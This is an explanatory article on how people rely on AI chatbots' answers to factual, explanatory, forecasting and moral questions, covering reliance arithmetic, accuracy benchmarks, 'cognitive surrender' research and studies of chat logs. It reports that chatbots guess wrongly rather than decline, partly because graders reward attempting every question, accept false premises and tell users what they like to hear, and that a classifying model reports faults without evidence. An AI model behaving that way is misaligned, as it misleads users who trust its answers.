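# Asking AI chatbots questions of fact and opinion: how people rely on the answers, and what it does to their judgement

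## What relying on a chatbot's answer means

An AI chatbot is a computer program that writes answers to questions asked in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People ask them what is true, how things work, why something happened, what to do about a difficult landlord and where house prices will go next year. ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, by Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026). A search engine mostly returns a list of pages, and the reader has to choose some and put an answer together, whereas a chatbot writes the answer and leaves the reader to decide whether to accept it. Researchers now study how people make that decision, and how making it many times a day affects their judgement.

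### Five kinds of question

How risky it is to take an answer depends partly on whether anyone can check it, and when.

A question of fact, such as "What year did the Berlin Wall fall?", has one right answer that you can look up in a reference book. Most experiments on reliance use questions like this because researchers need an answer key.

"How do I get candle wax out of a carpet?" is a how question. The user finds out whether the answer works by trying it, usually the same day, though trying it could damage the carpet. Other how questions ask for an explanation, such as how a heat pump warms a house in winter. A textbook can confirm that kind of answer, but a user who only reads the answer doesn't find out whether it is right.

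Questions that ask why something happened are harder. "Why did my bread come out flat?" has several possible answers, and each would sound right on its own. The baker can test one by changing one thing and baking again, but historians can't rerun the fall of the Roman Republic, and they still argue about its causes.

Questions of opinion or advice, such as "Should I take the job in the other city?", have no known correct answer to compare the chatbot's answer with. The person asking can check some of the facts in it, such as rents, but if they take the job, they never learn how staying would have gone.

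A forecasting question, such as "Will mortgage rates be lower next summer?", has a right answer, but nobody can look it up until next summer. Even then, one outcome is little help in judging whether a forecast of 70% was good, because that takes many forecasts. People's questions often mix facts, forecasts and advice. Someone who asks whether to remortgage now wants all three, and may get them in one paragraph.

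### Where the answer comes from

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers then train the model further by rewarding answers that human raters or automatic graders score highly. Many chatbots also search the web and add what they find to the text the model works from, and recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. All of this has made answers more accurate, but the model produces a wrong date by the same procedure as a right one, and in the same grammar and tone, so the prose gives the reader little sign of which it is. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more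 confidently than ever*, Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor who also co-founded an AI company, calls such systems "plausibility engines" and points out that their makers optimise for speed, helpfulness and user satisfaction, none of which is the same as truth.

A model can also answer "I don't know", but whether it does depends a good deal on how developers grade it. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, notes that a test that rewards right answers without penalising wrong ones creates an incentive to attempt every question.

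### Reliance and its two errors

Relying on a chatbot means letting its answer determine your own answer, belief or action. Someone who only reads the answer, or who already agreed with it, is not relying on it. Experimenters can distinguish reliance from prior agreement by having people answer alone before showing them the chatbot's answer. Reliance is not a fault in itself, since people ask a chatbot so that they can rely on a right answer.

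It goes wrong in two ways. Overreliance is accepting a chatbot's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting a chatbot's answer when it is right. To measure them, researchers use the follow rate, the share of cases in which users adopt the chatbot's answer, and they need to count it separately for right and wrong answers. A single overall figure hides what matters. If a chatbot is right nine times in ten, an overall follow rate of 90% fits a user who adopts exactly the right answers, and it fits equally well a user who adopts nine answers in ten at random. (The section on questions with a right answer gives the rates that experimenters have measured.)

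Calibration is the match between how confident a person or model is and how often they are right. Someone who feels 80% sure about each of a hundred answers and gets about eighty right is well calibrated. If a chatbot's stated confidence tracked its accuracy, users could use that confidence to decide which answers to check.

By this definition, a person overrelies whenever they follow a wrong answer. Someone who always follows a source that is right 99 times in 100 will overrely once in every hundred questions, and this could still be a sensible policy. How much thought they gave the answer before adopting it is a separate matter, which the next section discusses under the term "cognitive surrender".

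### What following costs

A little arithmetic shows when following is a good bet. Suppose a chatbot is right with probability *q*. Users follow its right answers at rate *a* and its wrong answers at rate *b*. Whenever they do not follow, they use their own answer, which is right with probability *s*. The share of questions on which they end up right is

*q*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*s*] + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)*s*

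The first term covers the questions the chatbot gets right. The user answers these correctly by following the chatbot, but may also reject the right answer and still reach it alone. The second term covers the questions the chatbot gets wrong, where the user has to reject its answer and then find the right one without help.

In an invented example, *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.80, so users follow nearly every answer and are only slightly warier of wrong answers than of right ones. They would be right half the time on their own, so *s* is 0.5. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, users end up right on 0.9 × 0.975 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8875 of questions, or about 89%, which is far better than they would do alone. If the chatbot is right only 40% of the time, the same habits leave them right on 45% of questions, which is worse than not asking. The break-even point is near *q* = 0.46.

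| Chatbot right (*q*) | User alone | User in the example | User who follows everything | User who follows only right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The user in the example, who follows the chatbot uncritically, does worse than a user who follows only right answers. The gap is about 6 points when the chatbot is right 90% of the time and 25 points when it is right 40% of the time. The habit of following uncritically forms when the chatbot is nearly always right, because the user rarely has a reason to change. The user may then carry the habit over to a question where *q* is much lower.

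Vague scepticism does not help either. At *q* = 0.9 the user in the example does slightly worse than one who follows every answer, because they lose more by rejecting right answers than they gain by rejecting wrong ones. The benefit of being selective comes from the gap between *a* and *b*. If the two are equal, the user cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and the best policy is to always follow when *q* is higher than *s* and never follow when it is lower.

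The break-even point also depends on the user's own knowledge. For someone who would be right 80% of the time alone, with the same follow rates, it rises from 0.46 to about 0.77. An expert therefore needs a much better chatbot than a novice does to break even.

The formula assumes that *s* is the same whether the chatbot is right or wrong, which may not be true of real questions. Overreliance does less harm than the formula gives if the chatbot fails mostly where the user would have failed anyway, and more if it fails where the user would have been right. The formula also requires an answer key. Nobody can know *q* for a forecast until later, and many questions of advice have no *q* at all.

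### How often chatbots are right in late 2026

There is no single value of *q*. It depends on the model and, even more, on the question.

For hard factual questions, a useful source is AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis that covered 6,000 questions on 42 topics at its launch and that penalises wrong answers. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it guessed instead of declining. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put this rate at 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its cheaper sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol. The trend is not simply downwards. In September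 Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and the newer Astra is back up at 59%. (The firm revised the questions in between, as Artificial Analysis (2026) explains, so the September figures are not strictly comparable.)

Carbon's 11% is a share of the questions it did not get right, not of all its answers. It got 58% of all the questions right. Of the other 42%, it guessed wrongly on 11%, or about 5% of the total, and declined to answer the rest, or 37% of the total. When Carbon did give an answer, then, it was right about 93% of the time. The test's overall score seems to be the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, since that reproduces the scores of both Gemini models. On this reading, Opus 5.5's score of 48 implies that it got roughly 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong. It got more questions right than Carbon, but the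 answers it gave were right only about 79% of the time. For someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, the relevant figure is the share of given answers that are right.

The result also depends heavily on who designs the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. The same model scored 51% on Artificial Analysis's test.

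News is a different problem because the events happen after the model's training ends, so the chatbot has to find them on the web. In the most thorough audit of 2026, Suzgun and colleagues put 2,100 questions from same-day BBC reporting to six chatbots over two weeks in February. The questions were in six languages, with five answer options each. The top four systems got between 90% and 96% right, GPT-5 got 85% and the older GPT-4o mini got 69%. In a follow-up on one day's questions, removing the answer options lowered the six systems' accuracy by 16–17% on average. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi, against 89–91% in the other languages, and the chatbots answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Over 70% of all errors came from failing to find the right source; when the chatbots found it, they nearly always extracted the right answer. All six models now have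 successors, so the scores are probably too low for today's chatbots, but the BBC is unusually easy to find on the web, so accuracy on other outlets' news may be lower.

The most worrying result in that audit is that accuracy dropped to between 19% and 70% when the researchers put a subtle false premise in the question, such as a person might introduce by misremembering a story. The most vulnerable model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. So *q* depends on the user as well as the chatbot, and someone who is already a little confused gets worse answers.

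Later, smaller tests have had mixed results. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions around foreign propaganda and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). In the same week, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found several models repeating false claims that were circulating online, even after it had published corrections. Such results depend on which falsehoods the testers pick and what they count as a failure. A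 joint study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025 found "significant issues" in 45% of assistants' answers about news, but that figure includes faults such as poor sourcing, which affected 31%, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

Figures for chatbots' accuracy go out of date quickly, including those for health answers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* describes a study in which Nicholas Tiller's team asked five chatbots 250 questions on subjects that attract misinformation, and rated just over half the answers as correct. The study appeared in April 2026, but it tested the chatbots available in February 2025, which were several generations older.

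*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is at the other end of the scale, with 544 questions that almost anyone can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers started from questions that at least one leading model had got wrong, and wrote close variants of each to make families of four. They then put every question to 18 models six times each, without web search or other tools. The five best models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. By this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. This is a strict test, because one wrong answer in sixteen fails the family, but it fits someone who asks a chatbot similar questions every day and has stopped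 checking the answers.

Most of the wrong answers, 73%, came from misreading images, so the test is less relevant to people who only type. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family of four questions, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. Three correct answers from a model are therefore weaker evidence about the fourth than three from a person would be. Asking again is also an imperfect check, because about half of the shortfall, averaged over the models, came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

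Kelly and colleagues also compared the models with people, who got 91% of the original questions right, typically in about a minute. Across types of task, the models tended to be less accurate where people were more accurate (a rank correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, and did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, where the models did worst. On tasks like the last two, the chatbot tends to fail where the user would have been right, so overreliance does more harm than the formula indicates.

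Only 4% of the wrong answers declined to commit. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they failed, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The researchers did not count how often the models hedged when they were right, so these figures do not show whether users should treat a hedge as a sign that the answer is wrong.

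## The argument that asking replaces thinking

The argument that asking replaces thinking is that people who have a chatbot available often stop reasoning where they would otherwise have reasoned, and that they lose something by this even when the answer is right. Someone who works through a chatbot's wrong answer and misses the mistake overrelies on it just as much as someone who copies it without reading it, but the argument is about the copying.

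### Older ideas about thinking with tools

Psychologists were studying how people hand mental work to tools well before chatbots. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines offloading as using physical action to change what a task demands of the mind, so that it takes less effort. You offload when you tilt your head to look at a rotated picture, or set your phone to remind you of an appointment. The definition is neutral about whether this is good or bad. A person who sets a reminder still decides what to be reminded of and whether to go. Writers who contrast offloading with something worse are usually thinking of this control.

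Automation bias, by contrast, is a term for the errors people make when they rely on an automated aid instead of staying watchful themselves. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced it in 1996. A pilot who misses a fault because no alarm went off makes an error of omission, while one who shuts down a healthy engine because the system wrongly reported a fire makes an error of commission. Someone who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer also makes an error of commission.

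In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that some tools are part of a person's mind. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook and looks up a museum's address there, as someone else would recall it. They counted the notebook as Otto's memory because he always carries it, finds things in it easily and believes what he reads there without further thought. A chatbot on a phone is also always to hand, and many users believe its answers. But Otto wrote the notebook himself, so in trusting it he is trusting his own earlier judgement, whereas a chatbot's answer is new to the person reading it.

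Clark has since applied the idea to chatbots. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". He doesn't think every such system is good, and calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", which *Doom Researching* (2026) describes as critical practices for making sure thinking done outside the head improves the thinking inside it.

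Michael Lynch was more worried, arguing in *The Internet of Us* (2016) that people who get their knowledge by looking it up can end up knowing more but understanding less. Shaw and Nave, whose theory comes next, cite him for the idea of "epistemic outsourcing". Lynch had earlier imagined "neuromedia", a brain implant that gives its owner the internet's contents on demand. Turner (2022) argues in *Neuromedia, cognitive offloading, and intellectual perseverance* that such a device would threaten people's disposition to persevere with hard questions. Chatbots raise much the same worry, because a user who can have an answer at once gets little practice at persisting without one.

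### Tri-System Theory

Shaw and Nave (2026) argue in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that AI has added a third kind of thinking to the two that psychologists usually describe. System 1 is fast and intuitive, and System 2 is slow and deliberate. A well-known puzzle shows how they can conflict. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair would cost $1.20.

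Shaw and Nave call System 3 "artificial cognition", meaning reasoning that happens outside the brain, runs automatically, draws on patterns in data and responds to what the user does. They list several routes a person can take from a question to an answer, which the puzzle can illustrate.

| Route | What happens with the bat and the ball |
|---|---|
| Intuition | 10 cents comes to mind and the person writes it down |
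| Deliberation | The person notices that 10 cents doesn't add up and works out the answer |
| Cognitive offloading | The person sets up the equation, has the chatbot solve it and fits the result back into the problem |
| Cognitive surrender | The person glances at the puzzle, asks the chatbot and adopts its answer unchecked |
| Autopilot | The person pastes in the puzzle unread and copies out the answer |
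| Hybrid routes | The person checks the chatbot's answer and then adopts or rejects it, or adopts it and thinks up a reason afterwards |

In Shaw and Nave's account, a chatbot can support the other two systems, intuition and deliberation. It may suggest possibilities for the user to weigh, or point out a contradiction that makes them doubt their first thought. It can also displace both systems, because a confident answer may arrive before the user has formed a hunch and leave little reason to deliberate. Shaw and Nave expect displacement to be most common when people are short of time, know little about the subject, face a complex task, trust AI highly or want to avoid effort.

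Shaw and Nave distinguish surrender from offloading, in which a person delegates part of the work but keeps control of the reasoning. A person who surrenders stops judging the answer, and may even come to believe that the chatbot's reasoning was their own. Shaw and Nave do not call surrender irrational in itself, and they allow that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best thing to do.

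It isn't obvious that this requires a third system. Systems 1 and 2 are two ways in which one person thinks, while System 3 is somebody or something else giving the answer. A friend who is good at algebra could replace the chatbot in every row of the table. Shaw and Nave would presumably reply that chatbots are fluent, confident and effortless to consult, so people scrutinise them less. That may well be true, but their experiments compared people who had a chatbot with people who had no help, not with people who had a clever friend.

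### Whether anyone can observe surrender

Shaw and Nave define surrender as something that happens in the user's head, but they could record only whether participants opened the chatbot, what they answered and how confident they felt. They gave people seven puzzles like the one about the bat and the ball, with an optional chatbot that they had secretly set to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. When a participant consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they counted the case as surrender if the participant gave the chatbot's answer, and as offloading if the participant rejected it and got the puzzle right. By this rule, 73% of these cases were surrender.

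The rule can misclassify people in both directions. The chatbot gave a short explanation with each answer. A participant who tried to check the explanation and couldn't find the flaw did some thinking, yet counts as having surrendered. Such puzzles are also harder than they look. Levy (2022), in *What does the CRT measure?*, cites a multiple-choice version that left out the tempting wrong answer, and people still failed on 27% of trials. A participant who had met the puzzle before, on the other hand, could reject the chatbot's answer without thinking and would count as having offloaded. Offloading is also a strange name for this, because in Shaw and Nave's own list of routes, overriding the chatbot is a hybrid route, and offloading means making use of what it produces.

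When the chatbot is right, the rule can't distinguish people who checked the answer from people who didn't, because both will type the same thing. Shaw and Nave measured overreliance, and surrender is one explanation of it.

Their better evidence that people fail to scrutinise answers comes from an experiment in which some participants were paid for correct answers and told after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected wrong answers about twice as often as the others. It seems that some people could have caught the errors but hadn't been trying. But the feedback also showed participants that the chatbot was often wrong, and a sensible person would then trust it less, even without thinking harder about each answer. Because the payment and the feedback came together, the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

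Levy, writing before ChatGPT appeared, argues that some people who answer "10 cents" are deferring, whereas the usual view is that they are too lazy to reflect. They take the puzzle's wording as a hint that the answer is 10 cents, and accept it as they accept most of what other people tell them. Levy points out that good reasoning can lead to a wrong answer, as when a detective with misleading evidence names the wrong culprit. If he is right, the puzzles partly measure how readily people defer, and those who follow a chatbot's answer to them may still be reasoning properly.

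In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) grant that following AI advice is usually rational, which makes it hard to tell a loss of judgement from an efficient division of labour. To try to separate the two, they asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer. The chatbot got these details wrong almost every time, but people with access to it hardly ever declined. The researchers conclude that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain this, because the chatbot wasn't reliable.

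That doesn't quite follow, because what it was rational for the participants to do depends on what they had reason to expect, and they didn't know that the chatbot was nearly always wrong. When the researchers tried three leading models on the same questions, the models often got all but the hardest one right, so someone who used a model like those at home had some reason to expect a right answer. Whether or not the participants were being reasonable, the experiment does show that an available answer makes people much less likely to say they don't know.

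*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) draws a similar inference from schoolwork. It reports that students retained less mathematical knowledge after generative AI arrived, and interprets this as "the behavioral signature" of surrender across a population. It argues that calculators and search engines caused no such decline because they left the reasoning to the student. But the decline would also fit students who carefully checked every answer and did fewer problems themselves.

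Experimenters could get more direct evidence by recording how long people spend reading, having them think aloud, or asking them to explain the answer they gave. They could also have the chatbot give an explanation that plainly contradicts its own answer. Someone who adopts that answer has not scrutinised it, however clever or trusting they are.

Researchers have not settled on what these terms mean, so until such tests are common, it is best to check what each study counted. Shaw and Nave write that users may not know when or why they have deferred, whereas *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), which is about programmers, says surrender can be intentional. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) treats deference and offloading as nearly the same thing. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) treats taking on a belief from AI as a special case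 of offloading, in which what the person hands over then guides their actions and later reasoning.

### Facts and explanations

Taking a fact on trust is ordinary. You know your own date of birth because somebody told you, and checking the hospital's records would add little. If people asked chatbots only for facts, the main worry would be wrong answers.

Someone who asks a "why" question usually wants more than a correct answer. Suppose a person learns that faulty wiring caused a house fire but has no idea how wiring could start one. They have the right answer, but many philosophers would say they don't understand why the house burned down. Hazlett's *Understanding and Testimony* discusses this example and the view it describes as traditional, that you can't give someone understanding by telling them something, as you can with a fact. On this view, they have to grasp for themselves how the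 cause leads to the effect.

One argument for the view is that understanding is an intellectual achievement and taking someone's word is not. Hazlett sets out objections to both claims. If you come home to a shredded pillow and find the dog chewing a scrap of it, you understand at once what happened, without any intellectual achievement. Taking someone's word can also be hard work, because you have to grasp the concepts, interpret what the speaker meant and judge whether to believe them. Hazlett also doubts that the fire example shows what it is supposed to, because the person could just as naturally say "I understand why, it was the wiring" as "I don't really know why".

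This dispute matters less for chatbots than it may seem to. Nobody denies that a good explanation helps a listener who follows it, and a chatbot will keep explaining as long as the user keeps asking. The important question is whether the user follows the explanation. An experiment that scores only right answers can't show this, because people can correctly answer "faulty wiring" without understanding how it caused the fire. A better test would change the case, for example by asking whether a fuse would have prevented the fire.

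People are poor judges of how well they understand the way things work. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People rated themselves lower after trying to write out how the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it to be much weaker for procedures and for facts such as the names of capital cities. People seem to know whether they know a capital, but they mistake a vague picture of a mechanism for an explanation. Someone who follows a chatbot's account of how a heat pump works may never find out that they couldn't repeat it.

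Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett made a related argument about scientists in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They warned that researchers who lean on AI may think they understand a phenomenon better than they do. Researchers may also assume that the questions AI handles well are the only ones there are, and treat AI as objective when it carries its makers' assumptions. On their account, relying on AI could do harm even if nobody accepted a wrong answer, though the paper reports no experiment testing this.

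### Moral questions

Many philosophers think deference is even worse on moral questions. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagined an app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. He saw nothing wrong with depending on a map app to get around New York, but depending on the other app for his moral beliefs seemed wrong to him, even if its answers were true.

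The best-known argument against moral deference comes from Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*. In Hills's example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them further, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable and believes, on the friend's word, that eating meat is wrong. Hills grants that Eleanor may know this, but thinks she lacks moral understanding. She can't give the reasons, defend her view to someone who disagrees, or tell what it implies about leather shoes. Hills holds that adults who can think about moral questions for themselves have strong reasons to do so, and that "refusing to do so is unacceptable".

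Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that everybody takes moral advice, often for good reasons. One of her examples is a couple planning a wedding who wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. They stand to gain if the answer is yes, so they ask a friend whose judgement they trust. Other people may also be better at seeing that a remark is sexist or a situation unfair, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays, and asking them can teach you to see it too. Sliwa thinks the examples against deference disturb us for reasons other than the asking. When a man has to phone a friend to find out whether to ruin his suit to save a drowning child, what alarms us is that he doesn't already know.

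Sliwa has the better of this argument about ordinary advice, I would say, were it not that even her allies concede something.

 

Sreenivasan (2023) observes that even philosophers who permit moral deference agree that there is an objection to overcome. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) suggests that taking an answer on trust is less than ideal, because it gives less than full understanding, but isn't bad. It adds that ignoring a reliable adviser wouldn't bring understanding any closer.

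Howell's distinctions help sort the questions people ask chatbots. Someone who asks whether fish feel pain, to decide whether to eat them, defers only on a fact. Someone who asks how to weigh honesty against kindness to their parents wants help applying values they already hold. This troubles Howell somewhat more, but he is most troubled by people who adopt a new basic value on another's word.

He also defines deference by what sustains a belief. If advice gives you a reason and you then hold the belief for that reason, you are no longer deferring. Since chatbots usually give reasons, the same answer can produce deference in one user and independent judgement in another. An experimenter could distinguish the two by later revealing that the chatbot's verdict was arbitrary. Users who had relied on the chatbot's word should then drop the belief, while those who had relied on the reasons may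 keep it.

Sliwa's point about bias applies less well to chatbots than to friends. A chatbot has no stake in who pays for the wedding, but its answer can still favour the couple, because they write the question and developers train chatbots partly on what users like to hear. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review, argues that users ask leading questions, stop when they get a pleasing answer and treat it as independent confirmation. On this account, users steer the chatbot more than they surrender to it. If the review is right, people should follow wrong answers more often when those answers suit them. Tri-System Theory does not predict this.

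### The case for dividing the labour

Defenders of asking can say that no one has ever done all their own thinking. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig pointed to a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced the result alone. Each had to trust the others, and a physicist who insisted on checking everything personally would have known less. Levy likewise holds that much, perhaps most, of what we know comes from other people's word, and that deferring is often rational because others are better placed to judge.

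Accepting a chatbot's answers unchecked also improves a user's accuracy, as long as the chatbot is right more often than the user. Checking takes time. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and each check takes four minutes, the user spends 80 minutes for every error found. That is worthwhile for the dose of a medicine but not for a pub quiz. Someone who accepts the quiz answer without checking it has made a good decision about where to think, and can spend the time on something that matters more to them.

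Handing over some mental tasks does not necessarily weaken the mind in general. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), who include Risko, consider the worry well grounded for particular skills but less clearly so for basic cognitive abilities. They point out that training on a mental task mostly improves performance on that task, so basic abilities seem hard to change in either direction. This is an argument by analogy, and judging whether a claim is true may itself be a skill that needs practice.

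The comparison with human experts has limits. Patients can defer to a doctor because doctors have to pass exams, are watched by colleagues and can lose their licence. Patients also know which subjects a doctor is trained in. A chatbot answers questions about medicine and car repair in the same tone, and its correct answers make it no easier to predict where it will go wrong. Dividing the labour also requires someone to do each part. The 99 physicists trusted one another because each had mastered a piece of the work, but millions of people who take their view from the same few models add no independent judgement and will share the models' mistakes.

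Which part of the thinking people hand over also matters. *Doom Researching* separates using AI to convert a unit or find a reference from using it to decide which questions matter and what to conclude. People can't put the effort they save into better questions if the chatbot chooses the questions too. Pritchard, in *Extended Virtue Epistemology*, accepts that a process partly outside the head can produce knowledge, but argues that intellectual virtue can extend outside the head only to a limited degree. The person using a chatbot still has to take care in deciding when to ask it.

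### What each side has to show

The argument that asking replaces thinking depends on what people would have done without the chatbot. They would have taken many questions to a search engine or a friend, or not thought about them at all, and in those cases the chatbot displaced little reasoning. A good test would therefore compare using a chatbot with getting no help and with asking a human adviser who is right equally often. Participants would answer alone first, to show whether they could have caught the errors they later accepted. They would also have a chance to learn how often the chatbot is right, because otherwise researchers couldn't distinguish too much trust from a reasonable guess that turned out badly. To show lasting harm, researchers would also need to test people after taking the chatbot away.

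Defenders of the division of labour have to show that people delegate selectively. People should follow right answers more often than wrong ones, and should follow the chatbot less on subjects where it is weak. They should also be right more often than they would be alone, given the error rates of the chatbots they actually use rather than the roughly 50% that Shaw and Nave built into their experiments. Researchers also have to find out what people do with the time and thought they save. Someone who saves 20 minutes on a tax question may spend them on a harder problem or on television, and only the harder problem supports the claim that people are thinking about other things instead.

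Counting right answers does little to settle whether asking replaces thinking when the questions call for explanations or moral judgements. Researchers would have to ask users to give the reasons behind an answer, and then to judge a case the chatbot never mentioned.

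## What records of real conversations show

The companies that run chatbots hold records of what people ask for their own reasons, whereas in an experiment researchers choose the questions. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. The records show what people want from a chatbot and how it replies, but they contain much less evidence of whether people believed the replies.

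### Studying chats that nobody reads

Company researchers generally have a language model read a sample of users' conversations and sort each message or conversation into categories. The researchers see only the totals, partly to protect users' privacy and partly because there are far too many conversations to read.

At OpenAI, software first removes names and other identifying details. A model then reads a message and picks a label for it from a fixed list. It also reads up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because a request such as "10 more" makes no sense alone. OpenAI adds a little random noise to the counts before publishing them, so that nobody can use them to learn about a particular message.

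Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio) is a tool that lets researchers write their own questions about a sample of conversations, such as whether Claude pushes back on the user at any point. Claude answers each question for every conversation. The tool counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. It groups open-ended answers by similarity and drops groups that contain too few people or conversations. Claude then writes a description of each remaining group.

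The drawback is that nobody can open the conversations behind an odd-looking total to find out what caused it. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Claude will answer a researcher's question even when a conversation contains no relevant evidence. Asked about users' attitudes to running, it might conclude that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running, because they seem to prefer sitting down. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't include "nothing" as a possible answer, Claude will report a fault every time.

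Claude also tends to exaggerate in its descriptions, partly because its instructions favour naming harmful behaviour clearly. It can describe agreeing with a user as "uncritical sycophancy", or a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". Anthropic therefore advises against using the descriptions to estimate how common a harm is, and recommends multiple-choice classifiers instead.

When Anthropic checked the tool, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group. That check covered only what conversations were about, not judgements of how Claude behaved or how users felt, which a study of reliance needs most. Researchers can test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, and compare the labels with the text. OpenAI checked its own categories this way. But WildChat's users chat more casually than Claude's. When Anthropic let three outside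 research groups use the tool in 2026, it learned that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations.

### Asking, doing and expressing

Chatterji and colleagues sorted about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages, sent between May 2024 and June 2025, by what the user wanted. They counted a message as asking if it sought information or advice, as doing if it told ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email or a program, and as expressing if it did neither. Asking made up 49% of messages, doing 40% and expressing 11%. Among messages about work, 56% were doing and 35% were asking. The share of asking messages grew over the period. Later figures from the study, reported by Search Engine Journal, were 51.6% asking, 34.6% doing and 13.8% expressing.

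The 49% classed as "asking" does not measure how often people rely on ChatGPT's answers. The category includes both "Who was president after Lincoln?" and questions about how to choose a health plan, though only the first has an answer that anyone can look up. People can also rely heavily on ChatGPT while "doing". Someone who has it summarise the arguments for and against a new bypass is relying on it to pick out the arguments that matter.

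Asking messages had 4.45 good interactions for every bad one, and doing messages had 2.76, according to Search Engine Journal. ChatGPT may be better at answering questions than at producing things. But users' ratings don't show that the answers were good, because someone who had to ask a question often can't tell when the answer is wrong, whereas a user can see that an email is clumsy.

OpenAI now updates these figures regularly in a data series. The current version, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), came out on 26 October and covers a million messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026. Anyone may download and reuse its tables. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) charts the split between asking, doing and expressing for September. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, reported that asking was still the largest category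 outside work, and that at work people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing as they were elsewhere. About two thirds of messages are now unrelated to work, so asking is probably still the most common use overall.

The tables also sort messages by topic. Rijo (2026) went through all 24 tables for the marketing news site PPC Land in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. The last topic row below is what remains after subtracting the others.

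| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Seeking information, self-expression and other | 24.3% | 37.1% |
| *Related to work (all topics)* | *51.6%* | *32.2%* |

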